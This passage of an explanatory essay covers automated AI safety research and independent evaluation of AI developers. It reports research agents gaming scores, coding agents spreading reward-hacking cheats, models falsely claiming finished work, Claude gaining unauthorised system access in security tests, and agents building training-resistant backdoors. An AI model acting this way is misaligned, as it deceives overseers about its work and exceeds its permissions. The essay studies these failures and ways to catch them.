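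One task was to teach a model artificial concepts, such as a bundle of a colour, an animal and a shape. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had stopped using the public test and was optimising the held-out score directly. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates. It explained that only its best result counted and that it would have stopped much earlier without the competition.

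In another run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that would survive further training. Their methods reached the maximum score almost at once. Since they couldn't score any higher, the agents designed harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. This was the most successful of the three runs. The team repeated it with one fewer agent, and the agents again built harder tests. The team believes the agents did better research because they had no score to chase. That may be right, but a single task can't establish it, and another possible explanation is that backdoors are easy to test.

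The worst run was on a task with no natural score. The agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions, and language models scored the drafts. The agents soon noticed that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, so they kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The team asked them to try new ideas, changed the scoring and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. They were following the prompt, which had told them to maximise the score. The team also suspects that asking for evidence for a fixed conclusion encouraged them to cheat.

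Check-ins take little effort and revealed problems that a knowledgeable researcher had missed. But an agent can lie in its answer, and it may infer from a question about the competition what the researcher is worried about. The submissions are better evidence, since a string of near-duplicates is visible whatever the agent says about it.

### Cheating that spreads

The agents in all these experiments could see each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when some of that work is dishonest. Its 17 preregistered experiments covered 20,111 agents and six commercial models, although most used only OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna.

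Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the test, and to report a problem they couldn't solve. Only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

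The wording of the instructions also mattered. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. For agents who were told, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

Rejecting a cheat was not enough to stop others from copying it, as it still showed them a way to pass the test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted. When the record showed that it had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

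Cheating also carried over to new problems. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting each attempt in a new session, as Chen and colleagues did, is therefore a sensible precaution.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. So cheating doesn't inevitably spread, but Vaid tested only one Claude model and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were short programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody knows how often cheating would start and spread in a long research project.

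Keeping agents apart would prevent copying but slow the research. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from their sycophancy experiment, the best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, though they ran each version only once. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and also proposes an experiment in which rejected cheats are deleted from the shared record.

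### Designing a score that is harder to game

A research team can remove most of the reward for luck by using three separate sets of tests. The agents see their scores on the first set while they work. The team uses the second to choose among the leading methods and saves the third to measure the winner. In the PGR example, the highest scorer among 100 equally good methods would on average lose its whole 0.13 advantage on the third set. The agents must not see scores from the two reserved sets, even as a ranking. Arcadia Impact's leaderboard displayed held-out scores, which became another target to optimize.

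The final set should also come from a new source. A fresh sample of the same data would expose a lucky seed or a recovered label, but it would contain the same shortcuts. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data also worked on test questions the team had deliberately made different, so they recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

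Agents should work on several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues scored one group of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% and −11.9% on two others for the same fault. Averaging over several benchmarks won't help if they all reward the same bad habit, so the score also needs a check against that habit. In a run on a larger model, the top submission scored 48 points but refused too many harmless requests, and the best one that passed the refusal check scored 21.6. Without that check, the team would have chosen the less helpful model as the safer one.

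Feedback can be less exact as well as less frequent. If the test in the earlier example has 1,000 items, changing one prediction moves PGR by 0.005. A server that rounded scores to the nearest 0.05 would usually hide this change, though it would also hide small real improvements. To make lucky seeds less valuable, the evaluator could choose 25 seeds, train each method with all of them, and report the average score. If all the noise came from the seeds, averaging would cut the noise to a fifth, and the best of 100 methods would gain about 0.03 from luck instead of 0.13. Training would take 25 times as long, so a team might do this only for the leading methods.

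Making new test sets takes the most effort, because people still have to do much of the work. Li, Jin and colleagues had an agent write benchmarks for other research agents, and measured the benchmarks' difficulty partly with models whose scores the agent never saw. One of those models, Claude Opus 5, scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent designed alone, and 66 on one for which a person wrote a detailed plan and chose the source material. Each setup had only one run and the benchmarks covered different subjects, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But a test on which a model already scores 98 can measure little further improvement.

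## Safety research that no score can grade

An automatic score works only if somebody already knows the right answers. Before releasing a powerful AI model, a developer wants to know whether it would act against people if it had the chance. Giving it that chance would be dangerous, so researchers have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or signals from inside the model. This is a fuzzy task, meaning it has no clear scoring rule and people's judgement of it is unreliable.

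Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents doing this kind of research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe. The paper assumes that the agents are not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal, although they may still cut corners and make mistakes.

### The argument

One leading plan is to automate safety research one generation of AI at a time. Researchers start with an agent they have good reason to trust and use it to study a slightly more capable one. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new agent is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, they deploy the new agent and have it help assess its successor. A mistaken assessment can therefore result in an untrustworthy agent helping to assess the next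 agent.

The plan depends on fuzzy judgements even where the work looks mechanical. Suppose an agent trains a small model to lie and shows that a new test detects the lies. Somebody has to judge how well this result generalizes to a much larger model that nobody trained to lie.

People can also get such judgements wrong in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. The example shows that experts can share a mistake for decades, but not how often they do. Experiments eventually exposed this mistake, so physicists could correct it. In safety research, a mistake might come to light only when a developer releases a dangerous model, and by then it could be too late to correct.

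Developers train agents partly on human ratings. If the raters consistently reward a certain mistake, the agent learns to make it. Training also removes the errors that raters notice and leaves the ones they don't, which later human reviewers are likely to miss too. Agents may make other mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

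There is good evidence that agents produce bad work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. But the developers could catch these cases because they knew the tasks were impossible. Nobody can count the errors that everyone has missed, so this part of the argument rests more on reasoning about training than on measurements.

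Finally, somebody has to combine a large number of results into one assessment. This can go wrong even if every paper is sound.

### When a thousand papers count as three

Suppose ten papers each report that a new model passed a test. A safe model would always pass, while a scheming one would pass a quarter of the time. Someone who starts by thinking scheming is 50% likely, and treats the papers as independent, will put the chance of scheming at about one in a million after reading them.

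But all ten tests may rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would let a scheming model pass every test, the chance of scheming is still about 5%. Another thousand tests based on the same theory would not lower it. An experiment that checked the theory would be much more useful.

The same problem arises when researchers average many estimates, for example of how often a model lies. Let the error in each study have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two studies. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the average combines n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ²:

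variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As n grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. If the studies were independent, the variance would be σ²/n, so n correlated studies are worth as much as 1 ÷ [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] independent ones:

| Number of studies | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
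| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

A thousand studies with a correlation of 0.3 between them provide about as much evidence as three independent ones. The 0.3 is only illustrative, but even a correlation of 0.01 would cancel most of the benefit of a thousand studies.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be more correlated in automated research, because copies of one model share the same training. Errors can also become correlated suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model can't influence its own training, and if a new model learned to do so, that assumption would fail in all of them at once. Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, when they judged the risk of mortgage investments from years in which house prices had mostly risen.

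### Objections

Checking research may be easier than doing it. This is true of a proof in Lean, but less true of experimental design, where even the best models in the *Tampered ML* tests sometimes preferred the flawed version.

Researchers hope to make checking easier by splitting a hard question into parts. In a debate, two AI models argue opposite sides until a person only has to judge the one step their disagreement depends on. Bowkis and colleagues think this can help if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But some parts will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one. Debate also works best on a chain of logical steps, whereas a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another.

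To test whether debate helps, researchers need questions that somebody can already answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts problems that experts judge reliably, or using finished research that is too recent for the model to have read. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes giving safety researchers faulty work without warning them, to see if they notice. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form. Whether researchers notice is still worth asking, because those who miss simple planted faults will probably miss subtler ones.

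Another objection is that people make the same mistakes. Many published findings in social science fail to replicate, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human safety research contains undetected errors too. But they claim that automation makes the errors harder to find, partly because reviewers will have to read so much so quickly.

People could also respond to unreliable AI research by trusting it less, which would slow progress rather than create false confidence. This should work against random errors, but much less well against errors that the studies share. Suppose a reader averages the results of a thousand AI-written studies, each with an error variance of σ². The reader assumes that each study's variance is ten times larger than it is, but treats the errors as independent, and so expects the average to have a variance of 0.01σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the actual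 variance of the average is about 0.3σ², or 30 times as much. Readers therefore have to discount the whole collection and not just each paper, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to discount too little.

Progress on problems that can be scored might carry over to problems that can't. For example, a developer could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would learn to design good ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to design tests with the same flaw, and nobody can tell without a way to judge its designs. The evidence so far is mixed. One method that Anthropic's agents invented worked well on mathematics but made a model worse at judging programs. The researchers noticed because they could score both tasks, and they couldn't have caught the problem this way on a task that can't be scored.

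Using models from different companies should lower the correlation, since different models missed different errors in Litvak's test. Suppose the errors in two studies have a correlation of 0.3 when the same company's models did both, and 0.1 otherwise. A large number of studies by one company's models is then worth about 3.3 independent ones, and the same number split evenly among three companies is worth about six. Adding more companies can't raise this above ten, because the correlation of 0.1 remains. To lower that, researchers would also have to vary their methods and assumptions.

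### METR's review of a real assessment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a real overall safety assessment. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) bases its verdict on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training deliberately designed to go wrong, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models.

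These arguments are not independent. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that it may underestimate how often models realise they are being tested. That would weaken the evidence from both the good record of earlier models and the tests of current ones. The report also includes a review by Claude, which could share blind spots with the models being assessed.

Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, then reviewed the misalignment section (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers had access to the internal version, which included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public.

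Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic may therefore have reached the right conclusion on inadequate evidence. Limited capabilities will also become a weaker reason for reassurance as models improve.

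The withheld examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could not have known this. However, the review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on the internal report, so the reviewers couldn't check the underlying records. Anthropic could also veto the review or redact parts of it, though it removed nothing.

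Outside criticism can lead a company to improve its case. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has begun giving a METR team much better access, similar to an employee's, as it announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six evaluators have company equipment, office space and internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

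Preparing records to share with outsiders can expose problems before the outsiders read them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth case.

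The limits on publication became clear in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

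On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagree, but readers can't examine all the evidence to decide who is right.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued in September that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on an evaluator's judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. This would also help readers tell a demanding evaluator from an overly friendly one. Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping some research methods secret, since releasing them could speed up AI development elsewhere. But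 the secrecy leaves the public relying on expert judgement of a fuzzy question, the kind of judgement Bowkis and colleagues distrust.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The October review shows that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic, but close ties could still cause shared mistakes, because people who often talk to each other tend to adopt the same assumptions. Adding evaluators, as Anthropic has done with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, makes such mistakes less likely only if at least two of them examine the same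 question with different methods.
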